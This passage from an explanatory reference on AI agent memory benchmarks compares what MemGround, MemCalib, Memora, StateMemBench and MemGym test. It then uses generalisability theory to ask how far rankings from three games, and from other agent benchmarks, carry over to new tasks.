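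A full mark means that a demand is present, however light or heavy it is. LoCoMo has a full mark for cross-session use because most of its questions depend on an earlier session. But an agent that can find one fact in one earlier session may still be unable to combine facts from thirty sessions.

Huang and colleagues also name four demands that none of these seven tests covers: deleting something on instruction, revising memory as a long project changes, repairing the agent's own earlier errors in memory, and doing work in which later sessions depend on what the agent wrote in earlier ones. A month of work on the billing software could easily involve all four.

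### MemGround on the same eight demands

The ratings in the next table are this reference's own, because neither Huang and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues rate MemGround in this way. The ratings are based on the definitions above and the games' rules, prompts and sample questions. Each rating depends on what the model has to do, regardless of which kind of memory the designers meant the game to test.

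| Demand | Role-play logs | *No Case* | *Type Help* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental writing | Half: the model condenses the log as it reads but never acts on what it has stored | Full: the agent uses keywords from earlier fragments to open new ones | Full: the agent guesses filenames from the files it has read |
| Update | Half: injuries and supplies change, but a question may concern only a past scene | Half: the facts of the case are fixed, but the agent revises its view of who said what | Full: people change rooms, and the next filename depends on where they are now |
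| Conflict | Half: characters say one thing and think another | Half: a visitor claims to be Siwon's spirit and then a judge, but the main job is to attribute and order statements | None: clues are ambiguous, not contradictory |
| Consolidation | Half: fewer than half of the questions seem to need several sections | Full: the complete timeline draws on 54 fragments | Full: the naming rules and the story emerge only from many files |
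| Temporal order | Half: sequence matters, but the log already presents events in order | Full: the agent reconstructs each witness's timeline | Full: filenames contain time slots |
| Cross-session use | Half: later sections depend on earlier ones, within one log | Half: later fragments depend on earlier ones, within one run | Half: later files depend on earlier ones, within one run |
| Past failures | None: the failures in the log are the players' own | Half: the agent can submit a new ordering after a wrong one | Half: the prompt tells the agent not to retry a filename that failed |
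| Forgetting | None: the prompt tells the model to keep everything of value | None: old testimony stays relevant | None: old files stay relevant |

The half marks for cross-session use are generous, since no game in MemGround has a second session that draws on a first. They follow Huang and colleagues, who give MemoryAgentBench half marks when a question depends on an earlier chunk of the same text.

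The rating for consolidation in the role-play logs is based on the step sizes in MemGround's score for combining information across sections. The score moves in steps of 1/77, 1/55 and 1/40 on the three campaigns, which suggests that only 172 of the 409 role-play questions count towards it. On *No Case*, steps of 1/14 suggest that 14 of the 27 questions count, and on *Type Help*, steps of 1/18 suggest that 18 of the 46 do.

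The half mark for update in the role-play logs is probably the most debatable, because Ding and colleagues chose these logs specifically to test whether a model keeps track of a changing state. But a system that saved every line and never revised anything could still answer their question about what went wrong in the failed ritual and what the party lost. If the question were which materials the party still has three scenes later, the same system might wrongly list the feather and the wax, which the party had lost.

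*Type Help* requires more memory updating than the logs do, although Ding and colleagues chose it to test reasoning. They prompt the agent to track who enters and leaves each room, because a person who has moved no longer belongs in the next filename for the old room. An agent that relies on an outdated location will guess the name of a file that doesn't exist.

On these ratings, MemGround has a full mark on four of the eight demands and at least a half mark on seven. Its coverage is broader than that of any single column in Huang and colleagues' table, though the comparison is loose because different raters assigned the marks. Ding and colleagues' complaint that earlier benchmarks are static also has some merit, since none of those seven tests has a full mark for incremental writing and two of MemGround's games do.

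However, the full marks all belong to *No Case* and *Type Help*, which supply only 73 of the 482 questions. The role-play logs supply the other 85%. The total number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly MemGround tests the demands that distinguish it from a conversation benchmark.

### Demands missing from the list

The eight demands are mostly about getting the right information out of memory. A deployed assistant also has to ignore information that doesn't apply. Suppose the billing agent's memory contains the pricing rule, a note that most customers are small shops, and a note that the lead developer is vegetarian. When someone requests a discount feature, the pricing rule should determine the code, the note about shops might influence a default setting, and the developer's diet should have no effect. If someone asks the agent to book a team lunch, it should consider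 the diet and ignore the pricing rule.

*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around this distinction. Each example has a request and blocks of memory, and each block contains several separate statements. Every statement has a correct level of influence on the response: ignore, bound (limited local support) or control (it decides an important part of the answer). Cao and colleagues made 15,000 examples from eight public question-answering datasets on health, general assistance and coding, and kept 1,500 for testing. They added irrelevant statements because most of those in the source material were relevant. A language model judges how much each statement influenced the response.

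All nine models tested did poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, giving every statement the right level of influence in 28% of its responses. It gave at least one statement too much influence in 53% of responses and too little in 36%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B overused memory in 80% of responses and underused it in 31%. Only Qwen3-8B underused memory more often than it overused it, in 62% of responses versus 50%.

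The 28% makes performance look worse than it is, because one misjudged statement makes the whole response count as wrong. A model that handled each statement correctly 85% of the time would get all of them right in only about 27% of responses with eight statements each (0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27). Cao and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning mode switched off. Still, MemGround would mostly miss the tendency towards overuse, because its judges check whether an answer uses the key evidence, and their instructions don't penalise an answer for also using an irrelevant clue.

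A related demand is to stop using facts that are no longer true as they change over months of use. Uddin and colleagues test this with the Memora benchmark, in which ten simulated people talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. In the quarterly version, each person has about 2,000 sessions, which together contain an average of 1,171 additions, updates and deletions of facts, 19% of them deletions. Answering a question in this version requires the assistant to consider 28 earlier sessions on average, compared with 1.3 in LoCoMo.

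Each Memora question comes with a list of facts that the response should include and a list of obsolete facts that it should leave out. The score, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA), is

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

where MPA is the share of required facts that the response includes, FAA is the share of obsolete facts that it leaves out, and λ is the number of obsolete facts divided by the total number of facts on both lists. Suppose a question has four required facts and two obsolete ones, and a response includes three of the four but also one obsolete fact. Then MPA is 0.75, FAA is 0.5 and λ is 1/3, so FAMA is 0.75 − 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.58. A metric that checked only for the required facts would give 0.75.

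Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. On questions that required plain remembering, A-MEM fell from 71.8 in the weekly version to 40.8 in the quarterly one, and Mem0 fell from 40.4 to 19.9. The average penalty for obsolete facts grew from 18.2 points to 29.5, out of a possible 300 across three kinds of question. For models without a memory system, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8. Uddin and colleagues attribute the drop to old material leaving the context window, which removes obsolete facts along with useful ones.

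Memora thus partly fills the forgetting row in Huang and colleagues' table, but it scores only what the assistant says. A system that keeps a deleted fact in its database but doesn't mention it gets full credit. That is fine for film recommendations but not for bank details a customer has asked the company to erase.

Changes to one fact can also make other facts out of date. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research project that has 1,600 annotators and therefore needs five external annotators. If the first number changes, the agent has to work out the second again, even though nobody has said it is wrong. The paper uses the term "state drift" for cases where the model has the relevant information but acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it.

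The benchmark StateMemBench has 234 scenarios about research, shopping and personal finance, with 322 scored questions. A program first generates a sequence of changes and computes the correct final state, and a language model then turns the sequence into dialogue. For each question, the program also computes the answer that an agent would give if it followed a particular shortcut, such as trusting the most frequent value. The grader can therefore tell an outdated answer from one that is wrong for another reason. Some scenarios test for the opposite error, discarding old information too readily, by including an original decision that still stands.

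With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the best existing method answered 20.5% of the questions correctly, and Fan and colleagues' system, StateMem, answered 36.3%. The model scored 14.9% when it had the whole conversation in its context window. The window's size can't explain this low score, since the shorter conversations are only about 3,000 tokens long. Fan and colleagues selected scenarios in which at least one lazy rule fails, so these scores don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

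They sorted failures on other benchmarks by type. Three of the four rows below come from MemoryArena, whose tasks are linked so that later sessions depend on earlier ones. In the LongMemEval row, the prompt contained all the evidence the model needed. The shares don't add up to 100% because some failures fell into other categories.

| Source of failures | Failures | State drift | Retrieval | Comprehension | Format | Reasoning |
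|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryArena, shopping | 200 | 63.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 9.5% |
| MemoryArena, search | 200 | 38.5% | 25.5% | 11.0% | 17.5% | 4.5% |
| MemoryArena, travel | 200 | 19.0% | 11.0% | 46.5% | 21.0% | 0% |
| LongMemEval | 36 | 44.4% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% | 2.8% |

Language models assigned these labels, and human annotators who checked them found less drift, so the drift column is best read as an upper limit. The LongMemEval figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 60%. Even so, the gap between shopping and travel is large for two parts of the same benchmark. A developer would work on drift after seeing only the shopping results, but on comprehension after seeing only the travel results.

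Everything so far concerns text, but many agents also have to remember what they have seen. In their survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026) catalogued 297 designs for memory involving images, video, sound or physical space, along with 82 benchmark records. They explain that a system can either keep the original material or convert it into something compact, such as a caption. Captions are easy to search and edit, but they lose whatever their writer didn't expect to matter. If the billing agent stores a screenshot of an invoice as "invoice with logo and total", it can't later recover which column the tax was in.

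MemGround involves no such choice, because every model receives text. Ding and colleagues describe *No Case* as a visual novel, but their version consists of written testimony. The survey's 82 records show that visual and other non-text memory is a substantial field of testing in its own right, although they don't amount to 82 separate demands any more than 482 questions do. The three games can provide no evidence about this kind of memory.

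### Tasks that only seem to need memory

A task can be long and full of detail and still require little memory. In *MemGUI-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted the tasks in existing benchmarks for smartphone-operating agents that require an agent to retain specific information from earlier screens. In AndroidWorld, a popular benchmark, they found 6 such tasks out of 116 (5.2%). An agent could fail all six and still score almost 95%. The instructions for most of the other tasks already contain the details the agent needs.

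Liu and colleagues state that memory tasks make up between 5.2% and 11.8% of existing benchmarks, but by their own counts, three benchmarks have no memory tasks and AndroidLab has 45 out of 138 (33%).

In their own benchmark, 115 of 128 tasks (89.8%) are memory-intensive. One task requires the agent to find an apartment's details in one app, look up a company's address in another, calculate the commute in a third and write up the result in a fourth. Agents that do well on AndroidWorld often do badly here. GUI-Owl-7B's score drops from 66.4% to 6.2%, and Agent-S2's from 54.3% to 27.3%. Memory is unlikely to be the only reason, because these tasks take 36 steps on average even when done efficiently, and 78% involve moving between apps.

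A more direct check is to remove an agent's memory. If its success rate stays the same, the tasks probably don't test memory. Liu and colleagues removed the running summary that an agent called M3A normally keeps of what it has done, and its success rate on a sample of 40 tasks fell from 32.5% to 2.5%. The summary also helps the agent keep its place in a task, so some of this drop may not be due to forgotten facts.

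*MemGym* uses the phrase "illusory memory pressure" for settings that appear to need memory but don't. This can happen when the agent can find the information again. If the billing software already has a variable called price_in_cents, an agent that has forgotten the week-one decision can recover it by reading the code. In *No Case*, according to MemGround's prompt, the agent can reread any fragment it has already opened, so an agent with poor memory could still put the testimony in order, though it would use more of its 600 steps on rereading.

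A model can also answer correctly without using memory if it knew the answer before the task began. MemGym includes a research track in which an agent has to carry facts from one search to the next. In early runs, models with no access to those facts still scored between 0.70 and 0.85 out of 1, because they had learned the material in pretraining. MemGym therefore uses fictional versions of the material. A language model picked out the methods, organisations, people, numbers and years in each example and invented replacements. A program then substituted them consistently in the questions, answers and documents.

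Scores without memory fell sharply after this change, but the paper's figures for the drop differ. The main text describes these scores as near zero, with a gap of 0.85 to 0.95 between having the facts and not having them. The appendix reports averages of 0.113 without memory and 0.808 with it, a gap of 0.694. It also notes that the developers fixed their checking procedure at around the same time, so the invented names may not account for the entire drop. By either set of figures, the first version mostly measured prior knowledge.

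Published games such as *No Case* and *Type Help*, which has a public walkthrough, carry the same risk. For the role-play logs, Ding and colleagues chose relatively new rule systems so that models would be less likely to know the rules. The logs are also partly protected because no walkthrough could include details such as player 6 rolling 64 against 55. Ding and colleagues describe no precaution for the two detective games, and they say that their in-context runs measure what a model can reconstruct from its context window "and internal parametric knowledge", meaning what it learned in training.

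There is some evidence that the models didn't know these plots well. In the two failures that Ding and colleagues analyse, the model had not opened the file with the answer, but a model that had memorised the story could have answered anyway. These are only two of 73 questions, though, and the overall scores don't show whether the models already knew the plots. GPT-5.2 got 11 of the 46 *Type Help* questions right, and any number of those answers could have come from training data. Ding and colleagues report no run in which a model answers the questions without playing first, which would be a simple way to check.

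Contamination could also distort comparisons over time. A model released next year might do better on *Type Help* because it has a better memory, or because its training data contained more discussion of the game.

MemGym's remedy of replacing names and numbers works when a question is about a particular method or year, but it would be harder to apply to a detective story. In *No Case*, a model that recognised the retired detective and the missing girl under new names could still recall how the story ends. To prevent that, the designers would have to change the events, so that the boy carries something other than an umbrella and Hobbes finds something other than a key.

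## Whether results from three games hold for other games

MemGround has only three games, and the models might rank differently on three others, even if MemGround's games tested every demand that matters and no model had trained on a walkthrough. Ding and colleagues' scores give some evidence about this, because five models played all three games without a memory system.

A rank correlation measures how closely two games agree on the order of the models. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation is 0.30 between the role-play logs and *No Case*, 0.00 between the logs and *Type Help*, and 0.70 between *No Case* and *Type Help*. Qwen came last on all three games, which raises all three correlations. The other four models finished in the order GPT-5.2, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini on the logs and in the reverse order on *Type Help*.

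Five models are too few for firm conclusions about how closely the games' rankings agree. If the models' rankings on two games were unrelated, their correlation would still be 0.70 or higher about one time in nine. Some ranks also depend on tiny gaps, such as the 0.2 points between Claude and GPT-5.2 on *Type Help*. Still, these scores are little help in predicting which model would do best on a fourth game.

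### Why more questions don't help

MemGround's sample size for a claim about games in general is three, not 482. A model that guesses filenames well opens more of *Type Help* and so scores higher on many of that game's 46 questions, but it may have no advantage in a game without filenames.

Psychologists who study language used to make a similar mistake. Suppose 40 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs and respond faster to the nouns. Researchers would draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, but the usual statistical test only assessed whether the difference would hold for other people, not for other words. If the nouns happened to be shorter than the verbs, the difference could disappear with a new list of words, and testing 4,000 people on the old list would not reveal this.

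Herbert H. Clark named the mistake in a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In statistics, treating the cases studied as a fixed effect means assuming they are the only ones of interest, while treating them as a random effect means assuming they are a sample from a larger set. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that many language materials have to count as a sample, because nobody could list every possible word or sentence. By the same reasoning, the three games are a sample, because nobody could list every possible game.

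Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated tests that allow for variation between people or between words, but not both. In extreme cases, these tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should, which would raise a 5% false-positive rate to at least 50%.

### The same problem in school science tests

Around 1990, several American states were trying practical tasks as an alternative to multiple-choice tests. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, studied how far pupils' scores on a few such tasks generalize to other tasks. In one task, pupils found out which of three paper towels soaked up the most water. In another, they tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places, and light or dark ones.

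Some pupils did well with the towels and worse with the bugs, and others did the opposite. Statisticians call this an interaction between person and task. It is separate from some pupils being better overall and from some tasks being harder for everyone. In five sets of data, two of them from the military, it was the largest source of error:

| Who took the test | Share of all score variation from the person-by-task interaction | Tasks needed for a reliability of about 0.80 |
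|---|---|---|
| Pupils, science experiments | 82% | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 49% | 15 |
| Pupils, California science assessment | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 35 |

Test designers had worried more about disagreement between markers, but it turned out to be negligible. Supporters of practical tests replied that the tasks weren't similar enough. Shavelson and colleagues answered that more similar tasks might represent the subject less well. They also found the same unevenness within a single task, in which pupils used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six closed "mystery boxes".

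They later had to qualify their interpretation in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, which discusses a criticism by Lee Cronbach and others that pupils usually did each task only once. A pupil who did badly with the bugs might have done well on another day. The 1993 report already had some evidence of this from 26 pupils who did the towel and bug tasks in both May and October. The interaction between pupil and task accounted for 32% of the variation in their scores, but the three-way interaction between pupil, task and occasion accounted for 59%. A few tasks on one day are still a poor basis for ranking pupils, but repeating the same tasks could remove part of the error.

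Language models may perform unevenly for quite different reasons than ten-year-olds do, but the method for measuring unevenness works for both because it requires only a table of scores.

### The calculation for MemGround

That method is generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. It splits the variation in scores into parts and calculates how much of a ranking would survive a change of tasks. For systems playing games, the simplest version is

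G = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ᵢ / n)

G is the generalisability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. The system variance, σ²ₛ, measures how much the systems would differ if each played every game of the relevant kind. The interaction variance, σ²ᵢ, measures how much better or worse systems do on particular games than their overall level and the game's difficulty would predict. The number of games is n. Difficulty doesn't appear in the formula because a game that is hard for every system doesn't change their order.

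*Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) works through the California science data. The variance between pupils was 0.298, and with one marker, the interaction and unexplained variance totaled 0.641. The generalizability coefficient (G) for one task is therefore 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.641), or 0.32. It rises to 0.70 with five tasks and 0.81 with nine.

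The same calculation for MemGround uses the fifteen scores of the five in-context models:

1. The models' averages over the three games are 36.5 for Claude, 34.6 for GPT-5.2, 32.3 for DeepSeek, 32.2 for Gemini and 17.6 for Qwen. The variance of these averages is 56.3.
2. Each score has a predicted value, which is the model's average plus the game's average minus the overall average of 30.6. For GPT-5.2 on the logs, this is 34.6 + 34.6 − 30.6, or about 38.5. GPT-5.2 actually scored 51.5, a gap of 13 points. The squares of all fifteen gaps add up to 644.7. Dividing by (5 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 8 gives an interaction variance of 80.6.
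3. The variance of the averages in step 1 is partly due to the interaction, because three games don't fully average it out. That part is 80.6 / 3 = 26.9. Subtracting it from 56.3 leaves a system variance of 29.4.
4. G is therefore 29.4 / (29.4 + 26.9), or 0.52.

A coefficient of 0.52 means that about half the variance in the models' averages would persist across new games. If someone tested many models on two separate sets of three such games, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.52. Reaching 0.80, a conventional target, would take eleven games (4 × 80.6 / 29.4, rounded up).

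### How far to trust the figure

The estimate of 0.52 is very uncertain because it comes from five models. If scores are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.95. If the five models were equally good on average, differences between them at least this large would appear by chance about 17% of the time.

Without Qwen, G becomes zero. The averages of the other four models have a variance of only 4.3, while the interaction alone should produce a variance of about 29.7, so the estimated system variance is −25.4. A variance can't be negative, so the convention, which Shavelson and colleagues also follow, is to set it to zero. The four stronger models are so close on average that their order could easily come from which games they happened to play. MemGround's scores do suggest, unsurprisingly, that Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct is weaker than the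 rest.

Other benchmarks also distinguish less well among strong models than among models of mixed ability. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) examined 350,000 judgments by nine language models of other models' answers. When the analysis included only ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four question sets. Even with 42 systems, the estimates of variance between systems were highly uncertain.

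The interaction variance of 80.6 also includes some sampling noise. Claude answered 12 of the 27 questions on *No Case* correctly, a result with a margin of error of about 19 points. If the overall score is as noisy as the share of correct answers, the limited number of questions accounts for roughly 37 of the 80.6. With unlimited questions on each game, G would then rise to about 0.67, and six games would reach 0.80. More questions on *No Case* would therefore help, but three games would still be too few.

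The same figure also includes luck in a particular run. An agent that happens to guess a useful filename early in *Type Help* may see much more of the story than it would on a second attempt. Ding and colleagues report one score for each model on each game, so nobody can separate this luck from a real difference in how well the model suits the game. Cronbach raised the same difficulty about pupils who did each task only once.

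MemGround also relies on a single language model as judge, and new games wouldn't remove that model's biases. Anand shows that with one judge, G has a ceiling below 1 however many questions there are, because the judge may consistently favour some systems' answers. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, he estimated this single-judge ceiling at 0.80 using six current judges and at 0.60 after adding three others, including a deliberately weak one. The problem is probably smaller in MemGround, where the judge compares each answer with a reference answer. On identical MT-Bench prompts, scoring with reference answers and a finer scale cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

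The results support the claim that models struggle with these games more strongly than they support the ranking. The error in a model's average score also includes differences in difficulty between games, which add a variance of about 21. The standard error of a three-game average is then the square root of (80.6 + 21.2) / 3, or 5.8 points. Claude has the highest average, 36.5, so its average over many similar games would probably lie between 25 and 48. Three games give only a rough estimate of how much difficulty varies, but it would be surprising if any of these models averaged 80.

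### One game for each tier

Ding and colleagues also draw conclusions about kinds of memory, but each tier has only one game. No analysis of their scores can therefore separate a model's reasoning-based memory from its skill at *Type Help*.

Campbell and Fiske gave the standard account of this problem in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They call every test a "trait-method unit" because its score reflects both the trait the tester wants to measure and the method of measuring it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure more than one trait by more than one method.

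A 1937 study of drives in laboratory animals measured hunger and thirst in two ways, with an activity wheel and with an obstruction box. Hunger and thirst scores on the wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each correlated with itself on a retest. Hunger scores on the wheel correlated with hunger scores in the box at only 0.48. The wheel scores evidently depended a good deal on the wheel itself.

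The study also shows that measuring each trait with a different method can mislead. Hunger in the box and thirst on the wheel correlated at 0.35. An experimenter with only those two measurements might have concluded that hunger and thirst were largely separate drives, while one who measured both on the wheel might have concluded that they were almost the same.

MemGround resembles the design with one method for each trait. The rank correlation of 0.00 between the role-play logs and *Type Help* might mean that tracking a current state and reasoning over remembered evidence are different abilities, or equally that reading a log and exploring a database require different skills. To find out, the designers would need to test both tiers in both games. For example, they could ask a question about state in *Type Help*, such as where person 9 was in the fourth time slot, and a question that requires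 a chain of deductions about one of the role-play logs. If a model's rank depended on the tier rather than the game, that would be good evidence that the tiers measure different abilities.

Only the surface state tier covers more than one story, since its logs come from three campaigns. GPT-5.2 scored 37.0 on *Terror on the Orient Express*, 55.1 on *Spring Snow Incident* and 62.5 on *Cold Wind Howling*. These scores differ by up to 25.5 points, although the tier, format and instructions were the same. The five models averaged 27.7 on the first campaign, 36.9 on the second and 39.3 on the third.

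These differences further weaken the claim that performance "sharply deteriorates" as the tiers rise. If Ding and colleagues had used only *Terror on the Orient Express*, the logs would have been 4 points easier than *Type Help* instead of 11, and the lowest tier would have looked harder than the middle one.

The models' order varied much less between campaigns than between games. GPT-5.2 came first in all three campaigns, and the rank correlations between campaigns are 0.80 or 0.90. Applying the steps above to the campaigns gives a system variance of about 100, an interaction variance of about 41 and a G of 0.88. With only five models, the 95% interval for G is wide, from about 0.40 to 0.99. But the result suggests that three campaigns may be enough to rank models on reading role-play logs, even though three games are not enough to rank them on games.

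Brennan describes the trade-off behind this difference. Narrowing the range of tasks usually makes scores more consistent, but it also narrows what they measure. The agreement between campaigns also can't show that surface state memory is a single ability, because all three campaigns share a format as well as a tier, and either could explain why the models ranked in the same order.

### Evidence from nine agent benchmarks

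MemGround's fifteen scores can show that a problem exists but not how large it usually is. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied generalisability theory to far more data, mainly from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which holds 29,923 runs by 54 models on nine benchmarks. They count a model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. The benchmarks have 33 to 307 tasks each and cover areas such as web browsing, programming, scientific computing and airline customer service. None is specifically a memory benchmark, so the results apply to agent memory only by analogy.

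The leaderboard also includes 13 scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that keeps track of its state, gives it tools and turns its output into actions, so a memory system would be part of one. Most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing, and only nine models appear on every benchmark. Hardy and colleagues therefore estimated the variances with a Bayesian model that can handle these gaps.

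They found that reliability depends heavily on whether the ranking is of complete systems or of the underlying models. For complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, the coefficients on the nine benchmarks ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. For the underlying models they ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because a model that does well in one scaffold may do worse in another. A company that buys a complete system and uses it for tasks just like the benchmark's can therefore rely on the ranking much more than one that plans to put the model into its own software.

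More tasks would hardly improve the rankings of models. Hardy and colleagues calculated the coefficient that each benchmark would reach with infinitely many tasks of the same kind:

G (unlimited tasks) = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₐ / k)

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘₐ is the variance from the interaction between model and scaffold, and k is the number of scaffolds. Unlimited tasks remove all error that varies from task to task, but not the error from how well each model fits the scaffolds. The gain over the existing benchmarks was at most about 0.10. Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, would improve only from 0.148 to 0.153.

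The result that bears most directly on MemGround comes from pooling the benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator can afford a certain number of tasks and wants to rank models on agent work in general. The tasks could all come from one benchmark or from several. For B benchmarks and N tasks in total, the error in the ranking has three parts:

error variance = a + b / B + c / N

The first part, a, comes from the choice of scaffolds. The second, b, comes from models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, and the third, c, comes from individual tasks. Spreading the same N tasks over more benchmarks reduces b / B and leaves the other two parts unchanged. In Hardy and colleagues' projection, moving from one benchmark to nine raised the coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75 without adding any tasks.

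Those two figures imply that b is about as large as the variance between models, so three benchmarks would give a coefficient of roughly 0.64. MemGround's figure is 0.52, or about 0.67 after the rough correction for question noise. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the scales are different and MemGround's estimate is very imprecise. Still, it suggests that MemGround's games are not unusually inconsistent, and that any three agent tests would leave much of the ranking in doubt.

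Results from a second collection, the Harbor Index, supported the general pattern Hardy and colleagues found. They also compared their estimates of each model's ability with results from four other agent benchmarks. The average rank agreement was 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for a simple average of leaderboard scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the confidence interval for the improvement over the simple average reaches zero in all four.

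The estimates also depend on which models and scaffolds were on the leaderboard. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, often designed for that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also note that a reliable benchmark can still be invalid. For example, a benchmark of fifty detective games might rank models very consistently by their skill at detective games without showing the billing company which model remembers how to store its prices.

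### The objection that the games were never a random sample

Someone might object that none of this applies to MemGround, because the formula is for random samples and Ding and colleagues picked each of the three games to suit a tier.

A sound version of this objection is that researchers may legitimately treat their tasks as fixed. Huang (2026) does this openly in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* He asks how much of a finished benchmark someone must run to reach the same verdict on two systems as they would from running all of it. The answer was 90% of the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 15% for AppWorld, a test of using apps through code. He adds that claims about future tasks need a different model.

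In generalisability theory, treating the games as fixed means counting the interaction between model and game as signal rather than error (Brennan gives the formula). If GPT-5.2 is unusually good at role-play logs, that counts as part of its ability at these three games. The only remaining error is noise in the scores. With the rough estimate of question noise above, MemGround's coefficient would rise from 0.52 to about 0.78. The scores therefore rank the models fairly well on these three games, but the lower coefficient applies to conclusions about "interactive environments".

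Psychologists raised a related objection to Clark's argument. They argued that experimenters often match words carefully between conditions instead of selecting them at random, which greatly reduces the bias Clark warned about (summarised in seminar slides by Schuurman, 2011). MemGround has a similar safeguard, since every model is tested on the same games. But this only cancels differences in difficulty, not a model's particular strength at one of the games, which the interaction measures.

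Careful selection can be better than random selection when the sample is small, because three random draws from all published games might well produce three shooters. Even so, Brennan writes that an investigator should at least be able to defend the tasks as "a reasonable representation of the domain" of tasks they might have used. Selection can also introduce bias. If designers keep the games that models play badly, for example, the scores will understate how well models play games in general.

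Shavelson and colleagues suggest including in the larger set any conditions that a decision maker would be equally willing to accept. If another detective game would have suited MemGround just as well as *No Case*, then the choice of *No Case* was partly arbitrary, and differences between such games count as error. If not, the designers should explain what *No Case* has that the others lack, and limit their conclusions to games that share it.

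The coefficient of 0.52 comes from games that the designers chose to be different from one another, so it may be too pessimistic for a narrower set, such as text-based detective games, and too optimistic for a set that also includes strategy games, simulations and games with pictures. Ding and colleagues don't say which set of games they mean, so readers have to decide which other games the results might apply to.

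## How memory systems change rank from one kind of task to another

Suppose the electricity company chooses its memory system from a ranking based only on questions about long conversations. The choice is sound only if the system that answers such questions best also helps most when an agent edits billing code. Researchers can test this part of the extrapolation inference by running the same memory systems on several kinds of task and comparing the rankings. In MemGround, both Mem0 and A-MEM raised scores on some games and lowered them on others, which hints that rankings may depend on the task, but it includes only those two systems. Three larger comparisons appeared in 2026.

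### Eleven methods on conversations and agent tasks

Huang and colleagues, who also listed the eight memory demands, tested eleven ways of storing memory with three language models. They kept the prompts, the agent's control loop and the helper model the same, so only the memory differed. The benchmarks were LoCoMo, MemoryAgentBench (which includes a version of LongMemEval), the household tasks of ALFWorld and the programming problems of BigCodeBench-Hard.

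Two of the methods use plain search, one by meaning (embedding search) and the other by matching words (keyword search). In four others, a language model first turns the history into one-sentence page summaries, linked notes (A-MEM's method), a graph of entities and their relations, or a tree of increasingly broad summaries. Distilled strategies and skill bundles turn past experience into reusable advice. Adapter tuning trains the information into a small set of extra weights. The last two methods put either the full history or the best-matching episode directly into the prompt.

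The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B as percentages. For the conversation benchmarks, each percentage is the share of answers that a language model judged correct.

| Method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | ALFWorld | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | – | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| Embedding search | 58.2 | 54.8 | 27.6 | 18.2 |
| Keyword search | 48.7 | 49.7 | 21.6 | 19.6 |
| Page summaries | 58.6 | 56.0 | 26.9 | 18.2 |
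| Linked notes | 45.2 | 49.0 | 26.9 | 17.6 |
| Entity graph | 68.3 | 62.7 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| Summary tree | 57.3 | 59.3 | 23.9 | 16.2 |
| Distilled strategies | – | – | 32.1 | 17.6 |
| Skill bundles | 53.3 | 53.3 | 22.4 | 13.5 |
| Adapter tuning | 39.9 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 14.2 |
| Full history | 66.9 | 19.0 | – | – |
| Best-matching episode | 27.4 | 11.3 | 26.9 | 13.5 |

The entity graph was the best method on both conversation benchmarks but below average on both agent tasks. On BigCodeBench-Hard it solved 24 of 148 problems, two fewer than the same model with no memory. Adapter tuning did badly on the conversation benchmarks but came second on ALFWorld. Huang and colleagues conclude that the best method "reverses" between the two kinds of task, and that developers should choose a memory method to suit the work.

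The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the table suggests. Distilled strategies, the top method on ALFWorld, can't be used on conversations because it needs records of past attempts, so it has no ranking there. Huang and colleagues report a significance test for only one pair of methods on ALFWorld, and neither method leads on conversations. Distilled strategies solved 43 of the 134 tasks and keyword search solved 29, a gap that would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time. Adapter tuning beat the graph on ALFWorld by 40 tasks to 31, but if the two methods' successes were independent, equally good methods would differ by at least that much roughly one time in five.

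The results for the other two models don't divide neatly into conversations and agent tasks either. With Qwen3-8B, the graph led on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BigCodeBench-Hard and came second on ALFWorld, so a developer who chose it for its LoCoMo score would have done well. With Gemma 4 26B, it led on the same three benchmarks but came last on ALFWorld.

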